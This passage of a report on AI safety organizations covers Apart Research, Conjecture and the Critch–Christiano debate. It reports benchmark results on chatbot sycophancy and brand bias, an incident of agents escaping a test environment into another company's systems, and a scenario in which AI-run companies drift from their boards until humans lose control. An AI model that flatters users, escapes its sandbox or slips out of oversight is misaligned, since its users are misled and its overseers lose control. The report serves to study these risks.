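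| Anthropomorphization | The chatbot presents itself as a person | 35% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1%, Mixtral 8x7B 76% |
| Brand bias | Favoring the developer's own products | 29% | Mistral 7B 1%, GPT-4 64% |
| Sycophancy | Dishonest agreement with the user's views | 13% | Claude 3 Opus 1%, Mistral 7B 32% |

The overall average was 48%, but the team wrote the prompts to provoke these patterns, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary chats are manipulative. The differences between models are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61%. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates. Kran and colleagues thought this might reflect the company's values, although such models also share training data.

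Two features of the method weaken the result. The judges were models from three of the companies whose models were being tested, and the Gemini judge rated Google's models more leniently on brand bias than the other two judges did. Harmful generation also doesn't fit well as a category of manipulation, since a chatbot that helps with a crime when asked is doing what its user wants. The paper's claim that some companies explicitly designed their models to favor their own products goes beyond its evidence, because the same bias could come from the training text.

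ICLR chose the paper for an oral presentation, a slot given to the top 1.8% of accepted papers, and the European Union's AI Office invited Kran to advise on tests for manipulation. One co-author, Sami Jawhar, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, took part in a March 2024 hackathon that Apart held with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR then hired him, largely because of that weekend, according to Apart.

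### What a fellow or a paper cost

By spring 2025, Apart counted 42 sprints with more than 3,500 participants, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 26 placements in jobs or other positions. It told donors that $5,000 would support one fellow and $100,000 would pay for four papers.

A rough calculation from Apart's budgets gives higher figures. Around the start of 2024, it needed $164,000 to keep going for six months. It raised about $680,000 in the year before spring 2025. If it spent at the earlier rate for its first 18 months and then spent the whole $680,000, its total spending was about $1.17 million.

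| Result | Number | Cost each, dividing the whole total |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow | 105 | About $11,000 |
| Known placement | 26 | About $45,000 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 22 | About $53,000 |

These are three ways of dividing the same money, so they should not be added together. They probably overstate the early costs, when the team was smaller, and they leave out free computing from partners. They also include the cost of the sprints in the cost of fellows and papers, which is fair if the sprints are mainly a way to find fellows. The 2025 plan is consistent with these estimates. It budgeted $954,800 for the year to produce 10 to 15 papers, or $64,000 to $95,000 per paper.

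Even the higher figures are modest by the field's standards. MATS (2026) offers its fellows $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. Over ten weeks, this is about $30,000 each, before housing, meals, travel and staff. But MATS fellows work with researchers from the leading laboratories, and a cheaper program is better value only if it changes more careers per dollar.

### Who would have entered the field anyway

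People who spend a weekend at an AI safety hackathon are probably already curious about the subject. Some would have entered the field another way, and there are more ways to do that now than in 2022. Anthropic's fellowship alone has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it.

Apart's early evidence came from surveys, in which participants said that a sprint had raised their chance of a career in AI safety by an average of 9.15 percentage points. In another result, which Apart cited in a funding request, 80% said that the weekend was worth at least two to ten times what they would otherwise have done with the time. People answer such questions while they are still pleased with the event. If the first figure held for the 5,000 participants Apart had counted by November 2025, the sprints would have added about 450 people to the field, but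 Apart knew of only 30 placements.

Incomplete tracking of participants may explain part of that gap. Kran said in 2023 that Apart had not had the capacity to follow everyone's career, and two years later it still had little data on people who attended at local sites. Some of the early jobs were also at Apart itself. Those are real jobs in the field, but they are weak evidence that other employers valued the training.

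The individual stories are stronger evidence than the surveys. Philip Quirke worked in information technology and had no experience of AI before joining Apart, then wrote five papers and became a research lead at Martian, an AI company. Luke Marks, later a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the fellowship had saved 1.5 to 2 years. Cameron Tice later founded the safety organization Geodesic Research. But Apart chose these examples because they went well, and talented people can often succeed by other routes. The evidence that Apart made a difference is strongest for people like Quirke, who started far from the field and could not easily have joined a full-time program.

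A fair test would compare fellows with similar people whom Apart turned away. In November 2025 Apart said it had more qualified applicants than it could support, so it could have chosen fellows from them by lottery and followed both groups. Suppose that after two years 30 out of 100 fellows worked in AI safety, and so did 20 out of 100 applicants who lost the lottery. The fellowship would account for only ten of the 30. At $11,000 per fellow, each additional researcher would have cost $110,000, compared with about $37,000 if all 30 were counted.

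If Apart did not want to draw lots, it could compare teams that just made the cut with teams that just missed it. Luck in the judging would help, because two teams with nearly the same score are probably about equally good. Neither test would measure the effect of the first weekend, since everyone in both groups has attended one. To measure that, Apart would have to turn away some people who had signed up, which is hard to justify when an online event has room for them.

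### The appeal of 2025

Apart received its first substantial funding in December 2022, when Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $130,050 for four hackathons. Small donations, a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and contracts with partners followed. Apart's income grew each year through 2024, and it hired more staff accordingly. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* records another grant of $161,280, which Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2025 for monthly hackathons.

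The later grant was far too small for an organization that now planned to spend nearly $80,000 a month. In spring 2025 Apart announced that its funding would run out in June and asked the public for $954,800, enough for 12 months. Salaries for eight full-time staff made up 73% of the budget. With $477,400 it could continue until the end of the year, and with $238,700 for three months. With only $120,000 it would have to cut staff and every program. Apart warned that without enough money it would have to disband the team.

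Kran said the immediate cause was a rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund. Apart had done better than it promised with its previous grant from the fund and was confident of getting another. He said the evaluator had rated Apart's application second-highest of those they handled, but the fund was too short of money to make a grant of that size. Kran denied a commenter's suggestion that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support. He said it had provided only a minority of Apart's money, and that he had trouble understanding why it had not given more as Apart grew.

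He also listed mistakes of his own. Apart had expanded on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and it had not kept track of how much money its funders had. Its staff were spread around the world and seldom met grantmakers in San Francisco or London, so they had few chances to answer doubts before a funding decision. Apart had told too few people about its research, and many still thought of it as a group that ran hackathons for undergraduates. It had also put off approaching donors outside AI safety, which Kran thought would take about two years to bring in money.

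One small donor asked why Apart had no reserve. A six-month reserve would have required $477,400, or 70% of what Apart had raised in the previous year, so it could have built one only by growing much more slowly. The Cooperative AI Foundation had a large reserve, but it also had one committed funder and a smaller staff.

The appeal raised $619,921, or 65% of the goal. At the planned rate of spending, that would have lasted almost eight months.

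### A new chief executive and a new research division

Kran stepped down as permanent chief executive during the campaign. He became chairman and served as interim chief executive until the board found a successor, while building Seldon, a for-profit AI security company that Apart Research called a sister organization. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, previously Apart's research engineer, succeeded him as chief executive.

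By November 2025 Apart had about four full-time staff, half the number in its spring budget. In its new plan, it asked for money in smaller amounts: $1,000 for a place in the Studio, $5,000 for a fellow, and $12,500 for a hackathon with more than 300 people. It would also hire a communications person, a project manager or an engineer for $80,000 to $100,000 each. The sprints were cheap to enlarge, and the one it held that month with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, had more than 1,000 participants and 15 local sites. But Apart was short of staff time for the people it found through the sprints.

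In 2026 Apart set up a research division to study harmful manipulation by advanced AI, the subject of DarkBench. Apart's *About* page lists eight team members. Four are research scientists or evaluation engineers, including Akash Kundu, a co-author of DarkBench, and Jerome Wynne, who came from the UK AI Security Institute. Another coordinates the sprints, and one leads the fellowship. Kran said in 2025 that money was fairly easy to find for particular research projects but not for bringing in new people. The research division may therefore make Apart easier to fund, but it also makes finding new researchers a smaller part of what Apart does.

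The sprints have kept growing. Apart now counts more than 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects, but still gives the number of fellows as "100+", so the fellowship has probably grown much less. Apart also counts more than 60 publications, up from 22, but no longer specifies that they are peer-reviewed.

The hackathons' topics have followed current events. In April, participants in San Francisco worked on screening orders for synthetic DNA at Apart Research's *AIxBio Hackathon 2026* (2026). The September sprint that Schipper judged dealt with an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11–13 December, participants will look for ways to tell whether a person is steering an AI agent that has caused harm. One idea is to check when the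 agent acts, since an agent directed by a person tends to act shortly after receiving a message, while one running alone may act on a fixed schedule.

Apart's income in 2026 is unknown. It has twice as many staff as in November 2025 and is advertising for another researcher, so it has evidently found new money. The December event has $8,000 in cash prizes and four sponsors.

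## One system or many: the disagreement beneath the research programs

Aligned AI wanted a single AI system to extend its goals correctly. Encultured, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Prague group and the AI Objectives Institute worried more about how many systems, companies and states would affect one another. This difference reflects a dispute about what would cause a catastrophe. On the single-system view, the cause would be an AI that pursues something its operator does not want, and people could handle most of the remaining problems if every powerful system did what its operator wanted. On the many-systems view, AI systems that serve their operators well could still jointly produce an outcome that none of those operators wants.

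The most detailed debate took place online in 2020 and 2021. Andrew Critch, who went on to run Encultured, defended the many-systems view. His main critic was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021.

### What each side assumes

Christiano thought it plausible that AI systems would try to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they were much more capable than people. This would be less likely if developers could control what their systems try to do. He also expected existing institutions to handle much of the remaining problem. Companies and governments can use an aligned AI just as a person can, and AI systems that represent people can take part in markets and democracies and could help negotiate treaties.

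Christiano differed from Critch mainly in his trust in institutions, though he did not think they would adapt by themselves. He called improving them one of the most important things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) expected an "alignment revolution". Once companies could build powerful AI that obeys its user, they would face pressure to sell it, so many people and organizations would soon have it. Society would then become too fast and complicated for people to follow, and they would need algorithms to hold other algorithms accountable. Critch thought current laws were not ready for this. He called it a terrible idea to leave the problem to future AI systems, because people would be less able to check the answers.

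Critch calculated that if AI systems perform a risky operation a million times, each repetition must be about 99.99994% safe to give even a 55% chance that none causes a disaster. A developer who tests the operation a thousand times will almost certainly not see a failure that rare. The calculation doesn't favor either side of the disagreement, because people could respond by making each system safer or by changing how the systems interact.

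Critch also scored research areas out of 10 for how much new work in them would help prevent extinction. Reliability in unfamiliar situations, the area closest to Aligned AI's work, got 1, as did learning people's preferences. Interpretability and accountability each got 8. Computational social choice, which uses algorithms to combine many people's wishes into a decision, got 7. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

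Critch did not rate all research on many systems highly. He gave training several agents together a score of only 2, because he expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast-acting machines. He thought research on cooperation between separately trained agents had more potential, but that it might also help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people. That concern is awkward for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds such research, although Critch praised the paper that set out its field.

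The low scores for alignment research depend on Critch's claim that companies release a product once it is reliable enough. If so, better methods lead to an earlier release but not a safer product. Christiano thought that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases an assistant once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 12. If a new method makes reliability easier to achieve, the company may release a safer assistant, one that scores 8 for reliability and 4 for speed instead of 6 for each.

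### The production web

Critch turned his argument into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

1. Competing technology companies sell software that studies a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that automate their decisions pull ahead, and the others have to follow or fall behind.
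3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing trade more and more with one another. They form a "production web" that can run without any other companies.
4. Software and robots replace nearly all the web's human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
5. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they need. Courts find no harm, because consumers are paying low prices.
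6. Even the companies' directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. When everyone finally agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' well-defended facilities and cannot stop them.
7. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive and machines do not.

In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules loosen them to avoid falling behind. People die out in every version, because competition keeps pushing companies to produce faster no matter who automates first.

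Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it does not matter who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explained that the outcomes depend more on roles, such as producer and consumer, than on what particular firms do.

If Critch is right, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not prevent the disaster, because a competitor would take its place. He proposed giving all the systems strong preferences against displacing people, and also reducing the pressure to compete. He considered both valuable and arguably necessary. The Prague group's *Gradual Disempowerment* later extended a similar worry to culture and the state.

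### Christiano's replies

Christiano thought the systems in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. He asked why a company would maximize production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders, who want to benefit from what the company produces. In his view, an aligned AI chief executive would tell the board what was happening and ask for help avoiding it. If food and oxygen were running out, the AI would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made the same objection.

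Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first, even after it warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all the boards keep their meetings, but they fail to agree to do so.

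Christiano answered that an AI is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its board happy day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. He also noticed a tension between the story and Critch's earlier claim about reliability. The boards in the story accept less reliable AI in return for speed, so research that reduced this tradeoff would lead them to give up less reliability.

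They also disagreed about how much a company or country would lose by continuing to care about people. Christiano gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income while the average person saves 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is smaller, about 31%, and the person is still nearly 7,000 times richer. On these figures, people could spend generously on human welfare and remain influential for a very long time.

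Critch accepted that supporting people would require few resources in the long run, but he feared what would happen early on. Suppose two rival countries both want to preserve human values, and a group in one of them begins to care only about growth. The group's companies give that country a small advantage, so the other tolerates a similar group. Critch thought the two groups would cooperate easily because their goals were simple. Christiano doubted this, because an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese competitors would lose business to one that did not. Critch did not give a convincing example of such cooperation.

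Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. He argued that a few of them could force a slowdown, because the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. He also thought honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they would die along with everyone else. Critch still put the chance of extinction this century through a race between two or more cultures at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

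Christiano made the stronger argument about the original story, which explicitly gives the companies goals that their owners did not choose. The version with the board meetings is harder to dismiss, because the directors knowingly give up some control. But it also makes alignment research more valuable, since better-aligned systems would need fewer meetings. Shulman's reply works better against a danger that leaders can see coming than against a long series of small losses, none of which seems worth a confrontation with another country.

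Harm to outsiders is a better example for the many-systems view. An AI that faithfully serves the owners of a polluting factory may still poison a river. Christiano would expect a government with its own aligned AI to regulate the factory, so the disagreement here is about how well governments work, and aligning the factory's AI better with its owners would not settle it.

### The case for studying conflict between AI systems

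In Larsen and Lifland's 2022 survey, Larsen gave less than a 10% chance that work based on logic, mathematics and decision theory would help align an AI as capable as a person. He was discussing the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that uses game theory to study conflict between AI systems and shares staff with the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation also funds many experiments, so his judgment applies to only part of the foundation's work.

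Larsen also doubted that Encultured's game would help, because an AI that showed the hardest alignment problems might already be too powerful to stop. But he thought the game could be very useful if AI improved slowly enough for failures to appear early. He accepted that cooperation mattered, and the survey describes cooperation to slow AI development as necessary even if researchers are also trying to solve alignment.

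Two weeks later, Jesse Clifton, who would become a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and two colleagues defended technical work on conflict in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). They argue that two things must go wrong before aligned systems start a conflict that their operators would reject. An AI must lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its operator would want in a dispute, and it must also fail to get a correction from its operator in time.

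This could happen if developers had committed themselves to a design that cannot make believable promises, if AI advice had distorted the operator's judgment, or if a crisis had left the operator unable to intervene. One participant in the debate over Critch's story described a similar case, in which leaders overestimate their military AI and accept its advice to threaten automatic retaliation. Shulman thought any AI good enough to be given such power would predict the danger. The participant replied that leaders might trust it because it was good at other things.

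One objection is that aligned AI assistants could do this research later and much faster. Clifton and colleagues partly agree. They would postpone questions that can wait and study how to use such assistants without letting them make irreversible bargaining decisions. They also suggest that developers avoid rewarding an agent for beating a rival, because it may learn to value the rival's losses. This precaution might help even if alignment fails. The three still think that alignment research may be the better way to prevent conflict. Their claim is more modest than Critch's and easier to defend.

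### Where the groups stand

Aligned AI is closest to the single-system view. Armstrong called solving value extrapolation "almost sufficient" for alignment, and all the company's early experiments tested whether one system had learned the intended goal.

Encultured is closest to Critch's position, as one would expect from its founder's history. Its game would have tested whether an AI could live in a community, not just obey one user. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes the more limited claim that aligned agents can still miss agreements that would benefit them all. The Prague group studies many boundaries at once and argues that the boundary between an AI and its developers can't be treated alone. The AI Objectives Institute looked for the problem in markets that existed long before advanced AI, so it had the least reason to expect obedient AI to solve it.

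These are differences of emphasis. Armstrong's method could help an AI regulator as well as an AI trader, and nobody in the other four groups argued that misaligned systems would be safe.

### Evidence from teams of AI agents

When Critch and Christiano debated, few people had seen AI agents work together outside a laboratory. By 2025, companies were selling products that relied on teams of agents. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) mentions Anthropic's research system as an example and describes a study of how such teams fail.

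Mert Cemri and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, collected 1,600 records of agent teams at work. The teams used seven software frameworks for organizing agents. The researchers labeled what went wrong in each record and identified 14 types of failure. According to *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, each type is a problem with the team's instructions, a problem with coordination, or a failure to check the result.

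This is evidence that helpful agents don't automatically form a good team. But the agents on each team shared a task, so the study provides little evidence about rivals with different goals. The researchers also later built more reliable teams. Developers have good reason to fix failures that spoil a customer's task, but much less reason to fix those that harm outsiders.

The Prague group's 2025 study of AI–AI bias comes closer to Critch's concern. In it, language models favored AI-written product descriptions far more than people did. One such choice does little harm, but millions could take sales away from people who write their own advertisements. Christiano could answer that an assistant with different tastes from its user is slightly misaligned, and that correcting each assistant would solve the problem. The result fits both views because the study measured the models' choices, not their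 combined effect on a market.

Kosoy and Shulman suggested that aligned AI systems could work out how to cooperate once they were capable enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 Concordia contest is relevant to this suggestion. Very few of the language-model agents that participants submitted beat the organizers' strongest agent. Cooperation was evidently hard to improve with that year's models, although the organizers' agent may already have been good. The result is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far more capable.

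Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, also notes that an unusual case can mislead all the agents in a group if they are built alike, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Suppose three agents check a report and each misses 10% of the errors. All three will miss only one error in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they have identical blind spots. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the difference. This supports studying the whole group, but the solution might still be to fix a single system, since correcting a shared model would correct every copy.

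### What would change their minds

Christiano wrote in 2020 that an argument about the relative size of the risks would do most to change his view. A real case would be more persuasive than an argument. If several companies' agents honestly warned their operators that the agents were jointly damaging something everyone needed, and the damage continued because no company would stop alone, that would be strong evidence for Critch's view. If the agents had hidden the damage or ignored instructions to stop, that would be evidence for Christiano's.

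Critch said he would favor more work on alignment if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their AI systems do what the companies want. He did not expect them to stop, because they profit from AI that follows instructions. His view should also change if competing companies or governments agreed to a limit on AI that required sacrifices and kept to it using only existing laws and institutions, since he believed they were on course to fail at such bargains.

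Researchers could test the two views directly in a simulated economy where AI agents run companies and gradually exhaust a shared resource. One set of trials would replace the agents with ones that follow their owners' wishes more closely, and another would keep the original agents but let the companies make binding agreements. Christiano's position would be stronger if better agents alone saved the resource, and Critch's would be stronger if only the agreements did. If both changes helped, researchers would have to compare what each one requires. By the end of their own exchange, Christiano and Critch agreed that people need to be good at both alignment and cooperation, but they still disagreed about which a new researcher should work on.

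## Company or charity: can investors pay for alignment research?

Every new group needed to pay its researchers for years before it could expect results. Most groups asked donors for the money, but Aligned AI, Encultured and Conjecture formed companies and asked investors, who would expect a return. Conjecture, in London, was the second-largest alignment company of those years, after Anthropic, and its history is the fullest test of the arguments for and against relying on investors.

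Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, an online community that built large language models and released them for anyone to use. Conjecture announced its launch in April 2022 and named its backers, including Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX (Conjecture, 2022). Plural, an investment firm, also backed the company through its partner Ian Hogarth. Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022.

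### What investors could offer

The day after the launch, Leahy gave his reasons in Adam Shimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), an online question session. The founders had wanted at least $10 million to start quickly. Leahy said that grantmakers were good at small and medium grants but rarely gave that much, especially to an unproven team with unusual ideas. He had also found that venture investors attached fewer conditions than grantmakers did. He wanted Conjecture to be able, within five years, to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each testing a different approach to alignment.

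Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, objected that donors such as FTX already had plenty of money for this work. Leahy answered that FTX's fund did not exist when he and his co-founders were starting out. He added that a contract for $200 million a year from Open Philanthropy and FTX would change his plans, so he did not object to donors' money in principle but doubted there would be enough of it. FTX collapsed seven months later, which supports his doubts about relying on donors, although Bankman-Fried was also one of his investors.

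Companies can also compete for engineers. Conjecture promised in its launch announcement that its pay would be comparable to that of the largest American technology companies, and startups can offer shares as well. But two critics argued in 2023 that newcomers would learn more in a university group or a strong applied team at a technology company, because Conjecture had grown fast and had few senior researchers. Current and former staff, however, told a commenter that they expected their time at Conjecture to prepare them better for a career in alignment than a job on an unrelated team at Google.

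Encultured's founders saw paying customers as a source of honest feedback, and Aligned AI's founders saw sales as a way to get safety methods used. Both arguments apply best to failures that customers can notice.

### What customers and investors want in return

Suppose a bank buys an AI system to answer customers' questions. The bank will pay to reduce wrong answers from 5% to 1%, because customers will complain less. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether a far more capable system would deceive the people supervising it, because it cannot observe the benefit and its competitors would gain just as much from the findings. A reader of Aligned AI's announcement had a similar worry.

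Leahy's solution was to separate research from product development. Conjecture would train its own language models, and a largely independent team would build software products on them. The researchers would pursue whatever looked most promising. Leahy did not yet know what the products would be, but he said that opportunities in AI were "falling from the sky like candy", and he was confident that good research would yield commercial ideas without anyone aiming for them.

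Separate teams within a company still draw on the same money, and investors need growth as well as income. For example, a venture fund might put $1 million into each of ten startups and want to triple its money. If nine fail, the tenth has to return $30 million. A company that makes a small, steady profit and spends it on alignment research would satisfy its founders but not the fund. When asked how long Conjecture had before its investors wanted a profit, Leahy replied that they were more interested in progress. That is normal for a young startup, but investors are usually patient because they expect a large profit later.

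Perez raised the most serious objection, that profitable products are especially likely to speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Leahy thought Conjecture could avoid this because existing models had so many unexplored uses that the company could compete by testing product ideas quickly, without trying to build the strongest model. Conjecture's critics argued in 2023 that if a product succeeded, a rival could copy it and run it on a better model. Conjecture would then have to train a stronger model, which would add to the race, or rent one from a company such as OpenAI, which would help fund that company.

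In 2023, Conjecture's leaders argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because those companies' leaders wanted to, not because investors were forcing them. If so, a company whose founders do not want to build it is safer than its legal form suggests. But this argument does not address what happens when competitors copy a company's product. Founders who dislike the race may still have to choose between joining it and losing their customers.

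### Secret research and early results

Chin's *Conjecture (org)* lists three initial lines of research at the company: new ways of thinking about large language models, interpretability methods that work on large networks, and the history and philosophy of alignment. Larsen and Lifland reported in 2022 that the company acted as if advanced AI was five to ten years away, and that some of its staff expected it in two to four. These expectations help explain why its founders wanted a lot of money quickly.

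Conjecture's best-received early idea was that a language model resembles a simulator. It can continue a text in the voice of a doctor, a liar or a helpful assistant, and none of these characters is the model itself. A researcher who sees the model behave badly therefore has to ask whether the behavior is specific to one character or common to all of them. Two researchers who wrote as janus developed the idea and left the company in late 2022.

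A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In another project, Conjecture's researchers tried to address this with sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that separate the mixed activity into features that are easier to understand.

The company kept its research private unless an internal review approved publication. Leahy feared that some findings would help others build more powerful AI, and a group can publish a result later but can't take it back. Under the full policy, which he shared in July 2022, employees might not know what other teams were working on, or even that a project existed, but Leahy had access to everything.

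The question session gave an early example of the drawback of secrecy. A reader asked whether Conjecture's interpretability tools would still work on future systems that could act in the world. Leahy said he expected so, but that his reasons might be dangerous to share and would first have to go through review. Another reader later asked how the review had turned out and received no reply there. The secrecy may have been wise, but it left outsiders to take the company's word on a central question. Customers and investors were unlikely to scrutinize the company's reasoning themselves, since few of them could judge alignment research.

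### From transcription to cognitive emulation

In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a speech-to-text service it sold to individual users, who could already choose among several similar ones. The company's critics thought Verbalize was easy to use but no more powerful than Whisper, OpenAI's free transcription model, though they knew of no detailed comparison. They estimated that a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products. Verbalize had little to do with alignment, and it is hard to see how its sales could have paid for a billion dollars of research.

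The same critics say Conjecture first tried to raise a larger round from investors close to effective altruism, and went back to ordinary venture investors when that mostly failed.

In February 2023 Conjecture also replaced its research program with "cognitive emulation". It described the aim as building systems whose limits people can predict. It thought this would be much simpler than building an aligned AI as capable as a person, and a useful step toward one. Such a system would reason in steps similar to a person's. For example, if a manager asked it to choose a supplier, it would list the offers, compare prices, check delivery dates and record each step. If the choice turned out badly, the manager could find the step that went wrong. An ordinary model might choose a better supplier for reasons that nobody could trace.

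Conjecture's *Our Story* compares the company's strategy to that of the Wright brothers, who learned to control a glider before they added an engine. It likens large language models to engines and says the rest of the industry has neglected the aircraft. Conjecture also argued that the approach suited its customers, because businesses kept asking for AI that behaves predictably.

Conjecture's best answer to the conflict between commercial work and alignment research was to sell AI systems that were easier to understand and control, because customers would be paying for the same properties that the researchers wanted. The plan depended on how much capability customers would give up in return. Rival companies could sell systems that were hard to control as long as they usually worked, so Conjecture had to show that its own systems were nearly as useful. Readers asked for a concrete research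 plan, but by mid-2023 critics could find little public detail. In December 2024 the company published a new roadmap under the name "Cognitive Software".

### The 2023 critique and Conjecture's reply

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which appeared in June 2023, was the most detailed public attack on Conjecture. Its two anonymous authors were a technical safety researcher and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They thought Conjecture's published research, even taken together, would not meet the bar for a workshop paper, which is lower than the bar for a main conference paper. The company had grown from four employees to at least 22 in about a year, before it had a promising direction. They advised most people to work elsewhere, and funders not to fund the company until it changed.

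A commenter who had doubts about cognitive emulation called this test unfair. Conjecture had been running projects of about two weeks each and publishing preliminary results while it looked for one big success. Most such projects are supposed to fail, so the commenter preferred to judge how sensibly the team was searching. The critics replied that $10 million and more than 20 people was a lot of money and staff for a search, and compared Conjecture with the Alignment Research Center's theory team, which had three researchers. The commenter thought that only about eight people at Conjecture had worked on the public research, which would make the difference much smaller.

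Later events partly support the commenter. Sparse autoencoders became one of the most widely used tools in interpretability, and larger laboratories, including Anthropic, adopted them. But Lee Sharkey, lead author on Conjecture's post about the method, left after the company turned to cognitive emulation, as did many of its other interpretability researchers. The work benefited the field, which would have satisfied a donor, but it gave the investors who paid for it nothing they could sell.

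Citing confidential sources, the critics also said that Conjecture had described a more product-focused plan to investors than to the safety community. But the commenter had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders cannot verify either account, though any company that addresses both groups has a reason to emphasize products when talking to investors and safety when talking to the safety community.

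The two sides also disagreed about control. The founders held most of the votes, and venture investors owned about a third of the company. The critics suggested a rule transferring the founders' voting power to an independent board if, for example, advanced AI seemed close. Leahy had said in 2022 that no mechanism could reliably bind a person to act for humanity, and that most attempts were for show. He had pledged to remain in control instead.

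Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They said it relied on outdated plans and on private conversations that they could not properly rebut, and that it ignored their current direction. They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so publicly. The critics replied that more than 90% of their post came from public information and their own views. They had found too little published about cognitive emulation to say more, partly because of the secrecy policy.

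The reply also showed that the leaders' priorities were changing. They wrote that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence. If they were right, campaigning for a ban might do more good than their products.

### How Conjecture ended

Black resigned as a director in December 2023. Endole's company data page, *Conjecture Ltd*, lists the accounts for 2024 and the change from the year before.

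| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 25 | 21 |
| Cash | £7.7 million | £2.9 million |
| Total liabilities | £21.1 million | £0.4 million |
| Assets minus liabilities | −£12.2 million | £4.0 million |

The large fall in Conjecture's liabilities most likely came from investors' loans turning into shares, a common way to fund young companies. Its accounts for those years never show enough cash to have repaid £21 million. If the loans did become shares, investors had probably put in considerably more than the $10 million known from 2022.

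Conjecture's fall in cash was more serious. It used £4.8 million in 2024, and at that rate the remaining £2.9 million would have lasted about seven months. Conjecture was still an active company in January 2026, so it must have cut costs or found more money.

By then its founders were also campaigning. Leahy and Alfour started a citizens' group in 2025 to press for laws against existential risks from AI, according to Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team*. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him as its US executive director.

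It is unclear whether the company ended mainly because it lacked money or because its founders had come to prefer politics. The accounts suggest a lack of money, while the 2023 reply suggests a preference for politics. Founder control had kept investors from redirecting the research, but it also made the company's future depend on what its founders thought was worth doing. Investors paid for about four years of work on a scale that grantmakers would not have funded at the time, but sales never replaced the investors' money.

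### What the three companies tried to sell

Conjecture sold transcription to individuals and later offered controllable AI to businesses, so its products moved closer to alignment even though it had dropped its first research program. Aligned AI stayed closest to its founding idea, offering businesses tools for measuring bias and coping with unfamiliar situations. Encultured moved furthest from its original plan, which was to sell a game to players, and ended up helping patients and clinicians with medical questions. None of the three is known to have earned enough from customers to fund its original research.

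Anthropic, which also took investors' money to work on safety, went public in November 2026 in an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record according to the Associated Press. Its success is weak evidence about the smaller companies, because it is a single success among many attempts and because Anthropic earned its money by selling some of the most capable AI models in the world, the business Perez feared alignment startups would be drawn into.

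### The safety startups of 2024–2026

In 2024 the online essay *There should be more alignment-driven startups* revived the argument for companies. The argument had become easier to make since 2022, when Aligned AI had to persuade businesses that their AI might one day misbehave in a new situation. By 2025 businesses were giving AI agents access to their files and accounts, so a startup that monitored agents could offer to solve a problem its customers already had.

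Founders had also become more impatient with grants. Luthien's complaint about slow grant cycles echoed what Leahy had said four years earlier.

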